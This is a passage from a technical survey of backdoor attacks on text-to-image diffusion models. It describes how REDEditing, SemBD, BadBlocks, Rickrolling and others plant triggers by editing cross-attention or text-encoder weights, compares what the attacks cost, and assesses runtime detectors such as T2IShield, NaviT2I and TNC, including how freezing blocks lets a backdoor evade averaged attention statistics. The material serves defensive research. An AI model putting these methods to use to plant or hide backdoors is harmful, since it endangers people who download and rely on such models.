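EvilEdit replaces one concept and leaves related concepts unchanged. If it replaces "cat" with "zebra", the prompt "a man feeds a cat" can produce a zebra in a scene that makes sense only for a cat. *REDEditing* tries to replace the related concepts too. A language model lists up to 20 matching pairs of attributes, such as cats eating fish and zebras eating grass. The attack then edits the matrices so that each attribute of the trigger produces the output of the matching target attribute.

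It adds a correction that keeps the output for the target's own name unchanged, so an ordinary request for a zebra still works. It rescales this term to balance it against the others. A second correction pushes the trigger's new output further from its old one. Like EvilEdit, the attack changes the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer and uses no images.

In the main test, which turned cats into zebras, REDEditing succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 82.0% for EvilEdit. The list of attributes raised the rate to 86.6%, rescaling raised it to 88.1%, and the final correction raised it to 91.3%. The reported improvement of 11% is the relative gain, and the absolute difference is 9.3 percentage points.

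REDEditing states that its FID on clean images differs from the clean model's by less than 1.3%, but its own figures show a rise from 19.47 to 25.34, or 30%. The 1.3% may come from the new value being 1.3 times the old one. REDEditing also reports an FID of 45.48 for EvilEdit, while two other teams found almost no change from the clean model. The settings of this re-run may therefore have been unfavourable to EvilEdit, so REDEditing's advantage on clean images is uncertain.

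The most useful experiment compares which matrices the attack edits:

| Matrices edited | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values, all layers | 91.3% | 25.34 |
| Values only, all layers | 85.9% | 49.54 |
| Keys only, all layers | 78.4% | 62.12 |
| Keys and values, last layer only | 32.2% | 104.97 |
| Keys and values, first layer only | 24.6% | 136.75 |

Editing one layer is not enough. According to the researchers, the unedited layers still supply information about the cat, and the mixture produces meaningless images. Values matter somewhat more than keys, which is plausible because values carry the content each position receives, while keys affect only how much of it the position receives.

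The FID column is harder to believe. Editing every layer includes editing the first, so editing only the first layer should disturb clean prompts less, not more. The explanation about mixed information also applies only to prompts with the trigger. The researchers may have included triggered images when they calculated FID here, in which case the column doesn't measure damage to clean prompts.

The failure of a single edited layer is compatible with the success of BadBlocks, which changed one block at the end of the U-Net. BadBlocks also trains the ResNet and other layers around the cross-attention, and it trains the block to produce the target whatever the earlier blocks contribute. The formula for a key or value matrix does not include the other layers.

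REDEditing produced much worse clean images on SDXL, with an FID of 92.07, and its success rate was 84.6%. The paper attributes this to stricter filtering of unsafe pictures in SDXL's training data, but that is unlikely to explain a test in which the target is a zebra, since a zebra is not unsafe content.

### SemBD: a trigger made of meaning

The triggers so far are particular strings of characters, even when they are ordinary words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ties the backdoor to a meaning instead. Its attack, SemBD, responds to a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. Both "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" and a sentence about a kitty running after a butterfly in the garden trigger it. The target is another scene, such as an astronaut riding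 a horse on Mars.

This uses the overlap that caused trouble for EvilEdit. Sentences with the same meaning have similar embeddings. If two embeddings differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their keys differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert W_K\rVert_F$ and their values by at most $\varepsilon\lVert W_V\rVert_F$. An edit that redirects one sentence therefore also redirects sentences with similar embeddings.

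SemBD edits the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit. Chen, Jiang and colleagues write 11 versions of the trigger sentence and push the keys and values of each towards those of the target sentence in an untouched copy of the model. A second term limits changes to the keys and values of fragments of the trigger sentences, so that a fragment alone doesn't set off the backdoor. The objective is still a sum of squared distances, but SemBD minimises it in repeated small steps instead of solving it exactly, so it needs some training, though no pictures.

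In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the language model GPT-5 wrote 100 new versions of the trigger sentence, and the backdoor succeeded on all of them. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, success rates were at least 99.7% on this model and 98.96% on SDXL. The rate was low or unstable when training included fewer versions of the sentence, so a single example is not enough to make the attack work reliably on new wordings.

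The altered model's FID was 23.83, close to the clean model's 24.49, but other measures changed more. The CLIP score on clean prompts fell from 26.44 to 25.32. When the altered and original models started from the same noise and clean prompt, their images had an LPIPS distance of 0.33, compared with 0.19 for EvilEdit in the same test. A wider trigger region seems to bring larger changes to ordinary images.

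The region also has no sharp edge. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured how often incomplete and merely similar prompts set off the backdoor, with 100 prompts of each type:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| A similar scene, such as a dog chasing a butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
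| Unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts about a butterfly in a yard produced the target although they mentioned no cat, probably partly because SDXL's embeddings of different prompts are close together. Average similarity to the trigger sentences was 0.91 for prompts without a subject, 0.94 for complete scenes, and 0.78 even for unrelated prompts. This makes it hard for the attack to separate the trigger sentences from other prompts.

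Without the term that protects fragments, incomplete prompts set off the backdoor about 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. With it, Chen, Jiang and colleagues report rates of 3.04% and 5.72%. These are lower than most of the table's rates for prompts missing a single element, probably because this test used fragments like the ones the backdoor was trained to ignore. The table's prompts were newly written and are closer to what users would type. Strengthening the term further did not reliably reduce false alarms, and it usually lowered the success rate. At one such setting on SDXL, the success rate fell to 72.56% and the false alarm rate rose to 10.33%.

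Such a trigger helps an attacker because a victim can set it off without copying an exact phrase. The victim still has to ask for this particular scene, though, and a person who asks for a cat in a yard and gets an astronaut will notice. Accidental activations make discovery even more likely.

Further training on clean pictures left the backdoor's success rate above 90%. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes a share of the weights. The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time after they pruned 30% of the weights. It stopped working when they pruned half, but by then the FID on clean prompts had doubled to 47.53.

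## What the attacker saves

Papers on small-scale attacks usually cite the number of weights trained as evidence that an attack needs few resources. This number affects memory use much more than running time, which depends mainly on how much of the denoiser's computation the training requires.

### Where the memory goes

Training a weight takes more memory than storing it. In 32-bit arithmetic every number takes four bytes, and Adam, the usual training method, keeps three more numbers for each weight $w$. These are the gradient $g$, which shows how the loss changes with the weight, a running average $m$ of past gradients, and a running average $v$ of their squares. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, each update is

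$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\delta}.$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A trained weight therefore takes 16 bytes. A frozen weight takes four, because it needs no gradient or averages. The total is roughly

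$$M\approx 16\,N_{\text{trained}}+4\,N_{\text{frozen}}+A ,$$

where $N$ counts weights and $A$ is the memory for activations, the outputs of layers that the computer has to keep until it has calculated the gradients. Activations take more memory when the attacker processes more pictures at once, or when the gradients have to pass through more layers.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives:

| What the attacker trains | Trained weights | Frozen weights | Total before activations |
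|---|---|---|---|
| Whole denoiser | 859.5M, 13.8 GB | 206.7M, 0.8 GB | 14.6 GB |
| Text encoder, with the rest of the model loaded | 123.1M, 2.0 GB | 943.2M, 3.8 GB | 5.7 GB |
| Text encoder, with only a frozen copy of itself | 123.1M, 2.0 GB | 123.1M, 0.5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Selected denoiser blocks | 18M, 0.3 GB | 1,048.2M, 4.2 GB | 4.5 GB |

Training 18 million weights instead of 859.5 million is a 48-fold reduction, but it only cuts total memory to about a third. Nearly all of the remaining memory holds the frozen weights, so training even fewer weights would save little more.

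The saving matters more for newer models. T5-XXL, the largest text encoder in Stable Diffusion 3, has 4,766 million weights. Training all of them takes about 76 GB of memory, not counting activations, and a frozen copy used as the teacher takes another 19 GB. With a low-rank adapter, as in MELT, the attacker needs only the 19 GB of frozen weights and a little more for the adapter, because the same weights act as the teacher when the adapter is switched off. This can let the attack fit on a single graphics card when training all the weights would not.

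### Why the running time falls less

Take one layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to give $y=Wx$. Training first runs the network forwards to get the loss $L$, then works backwards from the loss. At this layer, the backward pass needs two products:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=W^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}.$$

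The left-hand product passes the gradient to earlier layers, and the right-hand one is used to update $W$. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication. If a forward pass through the denoiser takes $F$ operations, training the whole denoiser on one picture therefore takes about $3F$.

Freezing $W$ removes the need for the right-hand product. It removes the need for the left-hand one only if no trained weights lie earlier in the network. BadBlocks, which trains blocks near the end of the denoiser, benefits from this because the backward pass can stop when it reaches the earliest trained block. But the forward pass still has to go through the whole denoiser to produce that block's input. If the computation in the trained part is a fraction $f$ of the total, the cost per picture is about

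$$F+2fF .$$

The saving in time per picture can't exceed a factor of three, even if the attacker trains a single weight.

The text encoder is at the opposite end of the model, so an attacker who trains it on the denoising loss must carry the gradient back through every layer of the frozen denoiser. This takes about $2F$ of compute per picture, plus a little for the encoder itself. It saves only a third of the time compared with training the denoiser, although the encoder has a seventh as many weights. Textual Inversion, which trains 768 numbers, takes about the same compute per picture.

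Rickrolling doesn't run the denoiser, because its loss compares the outputs of two text encoders. If one forward pass through the encoder takes compute $E$, each caption takes about $4E$, with $3E$ for the student and $E$ for the teacher. In *SnapFusion*'s iPhone timings, each denoising step took about 1.7 seconds and the text encoder took 8 milliseconds. Even if each step ran the denoiser twice, one denoiser pass took about 100 times as long as an encoder pass. Training on one caption with Rickrolling would then take about a seventy-fifth as much compute as training the whole denoiser on one picture. Phone timings don't carry over exactly to other hardware, but the gap is large enough that even a considerable error wouldn't close it.

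EvilEdit doesn't need gradients at all, because a formula gives its new matrices directly.

### The savings reported for BadBlocks

Wu and colleagues compared BadBlocks with three other attacks, running each on one NVIDIA A40, a professional graphics card. The times are for one epoch, a single pass through 20,000 training samples.

| Attack as listed | Weights trained | Time per epoch | Memory | BadBlocks is faster by | BadBlocks needs less memory by |
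|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | All 1,066M | 9.5 hours | 21.4 GB | 6.8 times | 3.8 times |
| BadT2I | Denoiser, 859M | 7.5 hours | 18.5 GB | 5.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Rickrolling | Text encoder, 123M | 3.2 hours | 7.0 GB | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| BadBlocks | Selected blocks, 18M | 1.4 hours | 5.6 GB | | |

The paper's main claim is that BadBlocks uses 70% less memory and 80% less GPU time than earlier attacks. These figures match the comparison with BadT2I. Compared with the text-encoder attack, BadBlocks saves only 20% of the memory and 56% of the time.

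The memory figures are plausible. Subtracting stored weights, gradients and Adam's averages from them leaves 3.9 GB for activations and other overhead when the whole denoiser trains, and 1.1 GB when only the selected blocks do.

The times are harder to accept, because a 5.4-fold speedup is well above the threefold limit that freezing weights allows. In the paper's appendix, Wu and colleagues ran BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion with and without freezing most of the denoiser, and the results are closer to what the arithmetic predicts. An epoch took 2.7 to 3.4 hours without freezing and 1.4 to 1.6 hours with it, so BadBlocks was 1.7 to 2.3 times faster. BadBlocks took almost the same time as in the main comparison, which suggests that the epochs were about the same size.

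BadT2I's loss might explain the rest of the gap, since it requires more computation than plain denoising training. If every picture passes through the trained denoiser twice, with and without the trigger, and once through the frozen copy, the computation is $3F+3F+F=7F$. That is 2.3 times as much as plain training, and BadT2I's 7.5 hours is also about 2.3 times the 3.2 hours typical of the runs in the appendix. If so, the headline saving comes partly from a simpler loss, which an attacker could also use when training the whole denoiser. The memory figures don't support this explanation, though. A frozen copy of the denoiser would add 3.4 GB in 32-bit arithmetic, but the BadT2I run needed only about 0.3 GB more than the runs in the appendix that had no such copy.

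The figures for VillanDiffusion are even less useful. The main comparison lists 9.5 hours and 21.4 GB, while the appendix lists about 3 hours and 18 GB. Neither set of figures represents the published prompt-based attack, which trained only adapters.

### Rickrolling in hours and in seconds

The 3.2 hours listed for Rickrolling is also much longer than the original result. Struppek and colleagues report planting one backdoor in about 100 seconds on a V100, an older card than the A40. Their timed run used more triggered captions than their standard setting and processed 19,200 captions, nearly as many as the 20,000 samples in an epoch of the BadBlocks comparison. That is about 0.005 seconds per caption, compared with 0.58 seconds per sample in the BadBlocks paper, so the supposedly identical attack ran about 110 times slower on the newer card.

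Inefficient hardware use could explain some of this. Wu and colleagues describe runs that processed one sample at a time, which leaves much of a graphics card idle. But a text encoder needs only milliseconds to process one prompt, even on a phone, so it is hard to see how training it alone could take more than half a second per sample.

The appendix suggests a better explanation, because its version of Rickrolling used captioned photographs, evidently trained the denoiser, and also took 3.0 to 3.2 hours per epoch.

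The 7.0 GB of memory suggests a different set-up from the one in the appendix, because training the whole denoiser with 32-bit Adam would need more than twice as much. It fits a run that trained the text encoder and kept the rest of the model in memory, since such a run takes 5.7 GB before activations. The two results may therefore come from different experiments. In either case, the running time strongly suggests that pictures passed through the denoiser, so the comparison probably did not use the published method.

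The true ranking is then the reverse of the published one. Wu and colleagues trained for five epochs, so a complete BadBlocks attack took about 7 hours, roughly 250 times as long as Rickrolling. BadBlocks trains a seventh as many weights but takes longer because it has to run the denoiser on every sample. An attacker would still have reason to use it if the target is one particular picture, because an altered text encoder can't teach the denoiser to draw that picture. For such a target, it is fairer to compare BadBlocks with training the whole denoiser, and the evidence supports a saving of about half the time and over two-thirds of the memory.

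### STEDiff's larger savings

Pan and colleagues report that their attack is up to 15.07 times faster than usual backdoor training and needs up to 82% less memory. These are best cases, and they don't independently support the results on BadBlocks because the two papers share an author.

Freezing weights alone can't produce a 15-fold speed-up, because it speeds up training by at most three times per sample. The attack would also need to process at most a fifth as many samples or use less compute per pass. This is compatible with the paper's explanation that only some noise levels matter for planting the backdoor, because skipping the others would reduce training.

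The memory claim also implies that the attack saves memory in some way besides training fewer weights. If the baseline needed 18.5 GB, as BadT2I did in the BadBlocks comparison, a cut of 82% would leave 3.3 GB, which is less than the 4.3 GB that the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone take in 32-bit form. An attacker could get below 4.3 GB by storing frozen weights in 16 bits, or by computing the text embeddings and latents in advance and then unloading the encoders. But those methods would also save memory when training the whole denoiser, so they would not be an advantage of attacking a small part of the network.

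### Three attacks in one framework

The most useful comparison comes from Lin and colleagues, who ran nine attacks in one framework, BackdoorDM, on NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards. They recorded how long each attack took and how much poisoned data it needed. For three attacks that replace one object with another, the results were:

| Attack | Part changed | Running time | Success rate, ViT | Success rate, GPT-4o |
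|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 32 matrices in the denoiser | 16.59 seconds | 37.1% | 61.1% |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Text encoder | 286.89 seconds | 95.4% | 96.8% |
| BadT2I | Whole denoiser | 13,859.40 seconds | 24.8% | 40.3% |

BadT2I took 3 hours and 51 minutes, 48 times as long as Rickrolling and 835 times as long as EvilEdit. It still had the lowest success rate at replacing an object in this test, according to both judges.

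Rickrolling took nearly three times as long here as in the original paper, probably because of different settings. EvilEdit's full title describes a backdoor "in one second", but the attack took over 16 seconds in this framework. The one-second figure may cover only the calculation of the new matrices, while a complete run also loads the model and saves the result. Neither gap affects the ranking, but with gaps this large, a difference of less than about threefold between attacks timed in separate papers is weak evidence that one is faster.

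EvilEdit was 17 times faster than Rickrolling, but this saved only four and a half minutes, so an attacker would more likely choose between them by how well they work. Rickrolling succeeded more often, but EvilEdit kept much more of what the user had asked for.

The attacks also differ in the data they need. EvilEdit used none in this test, Rickrolling needs only English text, and BadT2I needs no more than 500 captioned pictures for an object swap. BadBlocks needs more, because good results require a 10% poison rate, which would mean 2,000 poisoned samples in a set of 20,000. This is still a modest requirement because the attacker can pair one target picture with many ordinary captions.

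### The cost in money

Rental prices for graphics cards vary with the card, the provider and the length of the contract. At a round price of one dollar per hour, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the running times convert as follows:

- Five epochs of BadBlocks cost $7. Five epochs of the BadT2I run in the same comparison cost $37.50.
- In BackdoorDM, the complete BadT2I attack cost $3.85, Rickrolling cost 8 cents and EvilEdit cost half a cent.

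At ten times this price, the BadBlocks attack would save $305, and Rickrolling would still cost less than a dollar. Saving $305 could matter to a student, but it is unlikely to affect whether someone who wants to spread an altered model goes ahead.

These amounts cover only planting the backdoor, and testing it can take more compute. Suppose an attacker generates 10,000 pictures to measure FID, as Chen and colleagues did for MELT, with 50 denoising steps each. The denoiser makes two estimates per step, so testing takes a million forward passes. Training the whole denoiser for five epochs of 20,000 samples takes as much compute as about 300,000 forward passes. Changing fewer weights doesn't make testing any faster, because generating each test picture still requires the full model.

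An attacker may settle for a much smaller test, but even that is likely to take more computation than an attack on the text encoder such as Rickrolling. By the ratio from the phone timings, Rickrolling's 19,200 captions require about as much computation as generating eight pictures.

### Whether cheaper attacks lower the barrier

An attacker can fine-tune a free pretrained diffusion model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, put training a latent diffusion model on a 200-class image set at hundreds of GPU hours, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion took them about one hour. Wu and colleagues write that attacking a diffusion model can take nearly as much computing as training it in full, and that BadBlocks makes such attacks possible for people with ordinary graphics cards. The comparison with full training is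 misleading if it means training from scratch.

Attacks that need little compute also existed before BadBlocks. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues called BadT2I lightweight because it needed as few as 2,000 training steps. Rickrolling, which needs far less compute, appeared even earlier. The barrier that BadBlocks is supposed to lower was therefore already low, at least for someone who could spend a few dollars on a rented GPU.

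BadBlocks still helps attackers who want to use their own computer. Wu and colleagues say that it runs on an RTX 3060 with 12 GB of memory and an RTX 4070 Ti SUPER with 16 GB. Training the whole denoiser took 18.5 GB, which would fit on neither card without memory-saving techniques. But consumer cards with 24 GB, on sale since 2020, could hold even the largest run in the comparison. The text-encoder attack, at 7.0 GB, would also fit on both smaller cards. BadBlocks therefore mainly lets attackers use cheaper cards for attacks whose target is a fixed picture.

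Saving time matters more when an attacker wants many altered models. In the 37.5 hours that five epochs of the BadT2I run would take, someone could plant about 1,350 backdoors with Rickrolling, one after another. Struppek and colleagues also put 32 backdoors in a single encoder, so an attacker may not even need a separate file for each trigger. Defences that rely on recognising files or triggers found earlier are weak against this, because an attacker can make new variants so quickly. The same speed lets researchers build hundreds of backdoored models to test a detector, where earlier work had to rely on a handful.

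The attacker still has to get people to download the model. In Chou and colleagues' scenario, users test a downloaded model on clean data and keep it only if its images are as good as they expected. A backdoored copy can pass this test, but that doesn't give people a reason to choose it over the original. To attract users, an attacker may have to offer a new style or a model that makes better-looking images, which takes ordinary training and skill no matter how little work the backdoor adds. An attacker who impersonates a trusted source avoids this work, but the attack then depends on deceiving people about where the file came from.

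Zhai and colleagues also consider victims who pay an outside company to train a model for them. If that company is the attacker, it already controls the training and the victim pays for the hardware, so a method that needs less computation would save the attacker very little.

A faster attack also doesn't help the attacker get the trigger into the prompt. The attacker still depends on users copying a prompt that contains the trigger, trusting a tool that rewrites their prompts, or typing the trigger word themselves.

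Lu and colleagues describe an attack that works without a special trigger in the prompt. Their altered image model draws what the user asked for but adds a faint pattern to every picture of one class, such as golf balls. A classifier that the victim trains on these pictures learns to associate the pattern with that class. The attacker can later add the pattern to a picture of something else to make the classifier label it as a golf ball. When the researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch, classifiers trained on its pictures gave images with the pattern the attacker's label about 60% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the pattern.

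Plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion took little compute, but it succeeded only 2.5% of the time with one such pattern. Compressing pictures into latents blurred the pattern, and the denoiser tended to smooth away what remained. Lu and colleagues had to redesign both the pattern and the loss to improve the attack. Even then, it works only if the victim chooses this model to produce training data and the attacker can later submit pictures to the trained classifier.

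## Detecting a trigger while the model runs

A backdoor acts only on prompts that contain the trigger, so someone running an untrusted model can check each prompt as the model processes it and refuse suspicious ones. This method, called input-level detection, doesn't require knowing the trigger or which weights changed. But it can't show in advance that a model is clean, because there is little to detect until the trigger appears.

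A detector gives each prompt a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Papers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the scores separate the two groups completely. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which the defender still has to choose.

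Results for newer detectors don't show a simple relationship between the size of the backdoored part of a model and how hard the backdoor is to detect. An earlier test, of the first detector for text-to-image models, seemed to show that backdoors in a small part of the model are harder to detect, possibly because they disturb a run less.

### Attention maps that look alike

The first detector uses the cross-attention weights. Each word's weights form a map over the image, and in an ordinary run this map is strongest where the word's object takes shape. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a trigger makes the maps of all the words look alike. They call this the assimilation phenomenon and suggest that the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its target.

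Their basic statistic measures how far the maps differ from one another:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F .$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map of word $i$, averaged over the 50 denoising steps, $\bar M$ is the average of all $L$ maps, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The detector flags a prompt if $F$ falls below a threshold.

For a picture with only two positions and a prompt with two words, the maps might be $(0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$. Their average is $(0.5,0.5)$, each map differs from it by 0.3 at both positions, and $F$ is about 0.42. If a trigger changes the maps to $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$, $F$ falls to about 0.14.

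Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured $F$ for 3,000 clean prompts written by real users and 3,000 triggered prompts, using backdoors from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. Triggered prompts tended to have lower values, especially with Rickrolling, but the two groups overlapped considerably. A second version of the detector uses the covariance of the maps, which describes how they vary together, and separates the groups better. It learns the dividing line from prompts already labelled as clean or triggered.

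T2IShield detected triggered prompts with an F1 score of 88.9%, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that carry a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags). T2IShield can also search for the trigger by repeatedly halving a flagged prompt and generating a picture from each part, but this is too slow for routine screening.

The detector works on Rickrolling even though that attack leaves the denoiser and its attention layers unchanged. Prompt length may be part of the reason. The altered encoder produces embeddings close to those of the whole target prompt, including the padding after its last word. If the user's prompt is longer than the target, its later words get embeddings meant for padding, and their attention maps probably look alike.

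### How an average can hide an altered block

BadBlocks freezes most of the denoiser and changes only a few blocks. Wu and colleagues tested T2IShield's basic statistic on it with five text triggers. The detection rate was 94.2% to 97.3% without the freezing and 8.9% to 10.6% with it, although both forms of the attack succeeded about equally often.

Their explanation is that the detector averages the attention maps over all blocks. Suppose the denoiser has $B$ cross-attention layers and the attack makes the maps identical in $k$ of them. If the other layers all show the normal pattern, then

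$$F_{\text{attacked}}=\frac{B-k}{B}\,F_{\text{normal}} .$$

In the example above, $F$ falls from 0.42 to zero if all 16 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 lose all differences between words. If only three layers do, $F$ falls to 0.34, which may still be above the threshold.

This calculation leaves out the effect of an altered block on later steps. The block changes the noise estimate, so the next step starts from a different latent, and the unaltered layers respond to a picture that is turning into the target. Their maps may not be entirely normal, even though their weights are. But different words still have different keys, so the maps can remain distinct.

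The attack's designers ran this test on one detector, T2IShield, and used only the simpler of its two versions. It flagged about 10% of triggered prompts, but they report no false alarm rate, so the result doesn't show whether it did any better than chance. The formula in their paper also subtracts an average over blocks, while T2IShield subtracts an average over words. If their code follows that formula, they tested a different detector from T2IShield.

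The result does suggest that one way of combining the signals may let normal layers mask an altered one. A defender could avoid this by calculating $F$ for each layer separately, but that would require more thresholds, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

### Attention that changes too slowly

T2IShield averages attention maps over time as well as over layers. The same four researchers later studied how the maps change from step to step in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Their method uses the end-of-prompt token, which carries a summary of the whole text. In the early steps, this token's attention map normally changes faster than those of the other tokens, but it tends to change more slowly when the prompt contains a trigger.

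The simpler version of Dynamic Attention Analysis, DAA-I, measures the change in each map as $\Delta_i^t=\lVert M_i^{t+1}-M_i^t\rVert_F$. With the end token at position $L$, it then calculates

$$\sum_{t=3}^{5}\Big(\Delta_L^t-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\Delta_i^t\Big)$$

and flags the prompt if the result is too low. The other version, DAA-S, treats the maps as a network in which similar maps have stronger links. It solves an equation for how the state of each map develops under the influence of the others, and then compares the end token with the rest as before.

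For each of five attacks, the researchers made six backdoors, using four to set the detector's parameters and two to test it. They kept only triggered prompts that produced the target, and made the clean prompts by removing the triggers.

| Attack | AUROC, T2IShield | AUROC, DAA-S | F1, T2IShield | F1, DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.98% | 99.80% | 96.94% | 98.96% |
| VillanDiffusion | 88.91% | 99.49% | 80.00% | 96.51% |
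| EvilEdit | 57.06% | 80.19% | 7.75% | 74.82% |
| IBA | 94.12% | 97.54% | 0.71% | 66.67% |
| BadT2I | 59.86% | 61.26% | 22.22% | 60.47% |

The average F1 score rose from 41.5% for T2IShield's basic statistic to 79.5% for DAA-S, but much of this gain came from the choice of threshold, which was fixed for T2IShield and tuned for DAA-S on backdoors of the same five kinds. The average AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, rose only from 80.0% to 87.7%. The F1 scores for the last two attacks are also less impressive than they look, because flagging every prompt in a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts would give an F1 score of 66.7%.

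DAA-S hardly worked on BadT2I, which trains the whole denoiser, but it was nearly perfect on VillanDiffusion, which trains only a small adapter. So a larger change to the weights evidently doesn't guarantee a stronger signal.

Dynamic Attention Analysis is fast because it uses only the first few generation steps. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, DAA-I took 0.32 seconds per prompt and DAA-S took 0.41 seconds, compared with about 3.2 seconds for T2IShield, which finishes only after the whole picture is generated. For a clean prompt, the generation steps would run anyway, so detection adds at most 39 milliseconds with DAA-S and less than a tenth of a millisecond with T2IShield's basic statistic. The main benefit of Dynamic Attention Analysis is that it can stop a triggered prompt before the picture forms.

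The DAA-S detector, which the researchers had set up on Stable Diffusion 1.4, also stayed above 90% when they moved a Rickrolling encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision 6.

### Masking one word at a time

Zhai, who also led the work on BadT2I, introduced a detector called NaviT2I in 2025. It asks how strongly each word affects the activity inside the denoiser. For a prompt $y$, it replaces one word at a time with padding, leaving out very common words such as "the", and runs each new prompt $y_k$ through the encoder and a single denoising step. The score for each word is

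$$V_k=\frac{\delta(y,y_k)}{\lVert\tau(y)-\tau(y_k)\rVert_2}.$$

The numerator $\delta$ sums the average activation differences across all the denoiser's layers. The denominator is the change in the prompt's embeddings, so a word doesn't look suspicious merely because it matters to the meaning. NaviT2I then divides the largest $V_k$ by the average of the lowest three quarters of the scores. A high ratio means one word disturbs the model far more than the rest of the prompt does.

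Zhai gives two reasons for stopping after one step. The first is a proof that a prompt's influence on the noise estimate fades quickly as the noise level falls. The proof assumes a model that fits a finite set of images perfectly, so it applies only roughly to real models. The second is an experiment that switched between a clean and a triggered prompt during generation. The final picture followed the earlier prompt, even when that prompt controlled fewer steps.

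NaviT2I needs seven passes through the denoiser for a prompt with six words to mask. Longer prompts take more time, and most of the passes are extra work even when the prompt is clean. On an RTX 3090, NaviT2I took 1.24 seconds per prompt and T2IShield took about 7.4 seconds. UFID, another detector from 2024, took 33 seconds because it generates pictures from several variations of each prompt and checks whether the pictures remain too similar.

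Across eight attack set-ups on Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I averaged an AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 78.0% for the better version of T2IShield and 69.3% for UFID. It also detected Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer, with an AUROC of 99.9% when the target was a whole scene and 82.8% when it was a style.

### Noise estimates from one step to the next

All these detectors except UFID need access to the inside of the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* considers an outside auditor who can't see the weights or activations but receives a log of the noise estimates from the company running the model. The detector calculates the mean squared difference between neighbouring estimates:

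$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big).$$

Temporal noise consistency (TNC) concerns the differences in the model's predicted noise between steps. These differences follow a fairly stable pattern with a clean prompt but rise sharply at certain steps when the prompt contains a trigger, as the model departs from its normal denoising path.

The auditor first measures the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of these differences at each step for 500 clean prompts. The auditor then flags a later prompt if its difference exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any monitored step. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6, with lower values at the early steps, where the differences vary most, and higher values at the later, more stable steps. The choice of $k_t$ matters because checking many steps against a tight limit would flag many clean prompts by chance.

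Across five attacks, the detector averaged an AUROC of 90.8%, compared with 84.4% for NaviT2I. The paper reports that detection takes about 8.3 denoising steps per prompt. This figure is probably for triggered prompts, because the detector can accept a clean prompt only after it passes every monitored step. But those steps are part of ordinary generation, so checking a clean prompt adds almost no computation.

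Both detectors did worse on SDXL, where the average AUROC was 82.5% for TNC and 76.3% for NaviT2I. On Stable Diffusion 3, NaviT2I was no better than guessing at detecting BadT2I, while TNC scored 83.0% with a one-token trigger and 92.1% with a sentence trigger. For this model, the researchers had to measure differences between latents instead of noise estimates, since the model doesn't predict noise in the same way.

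### Changing the strength of attention

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, don't rely on a sign that appears by itself in an ordinary run. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a number $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

Raising $\lambda$ concentrates attention on the best-matching words, and lowering it spreads attention more evenly. SET measures how far the output $R^\lambda$ moves from the ordinary output ($\lambda=1$) for several values of $\lambda$, at several layers and steps. Clean prompts usually produce small, smooth shifts, while triggered prompts produce larger or less regular ones, in a pattern that differs between attacks.

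SET therefore learns from a small set of clean prompts which combinations of shifts are normal, rather than looking for a particular kind of shift, and flags any prompt that falls too far outside them. Li and colleagues report that it beats the best older detector by an average of 9.1% in AUROC and 6.5% in accuracy. Unlike methods that only log noise estimates, SET interferes with generation. The changed output feeds into later layers, so each value of $\lambda$ needs its own run of the denoiser.

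### Does the altered module matter?

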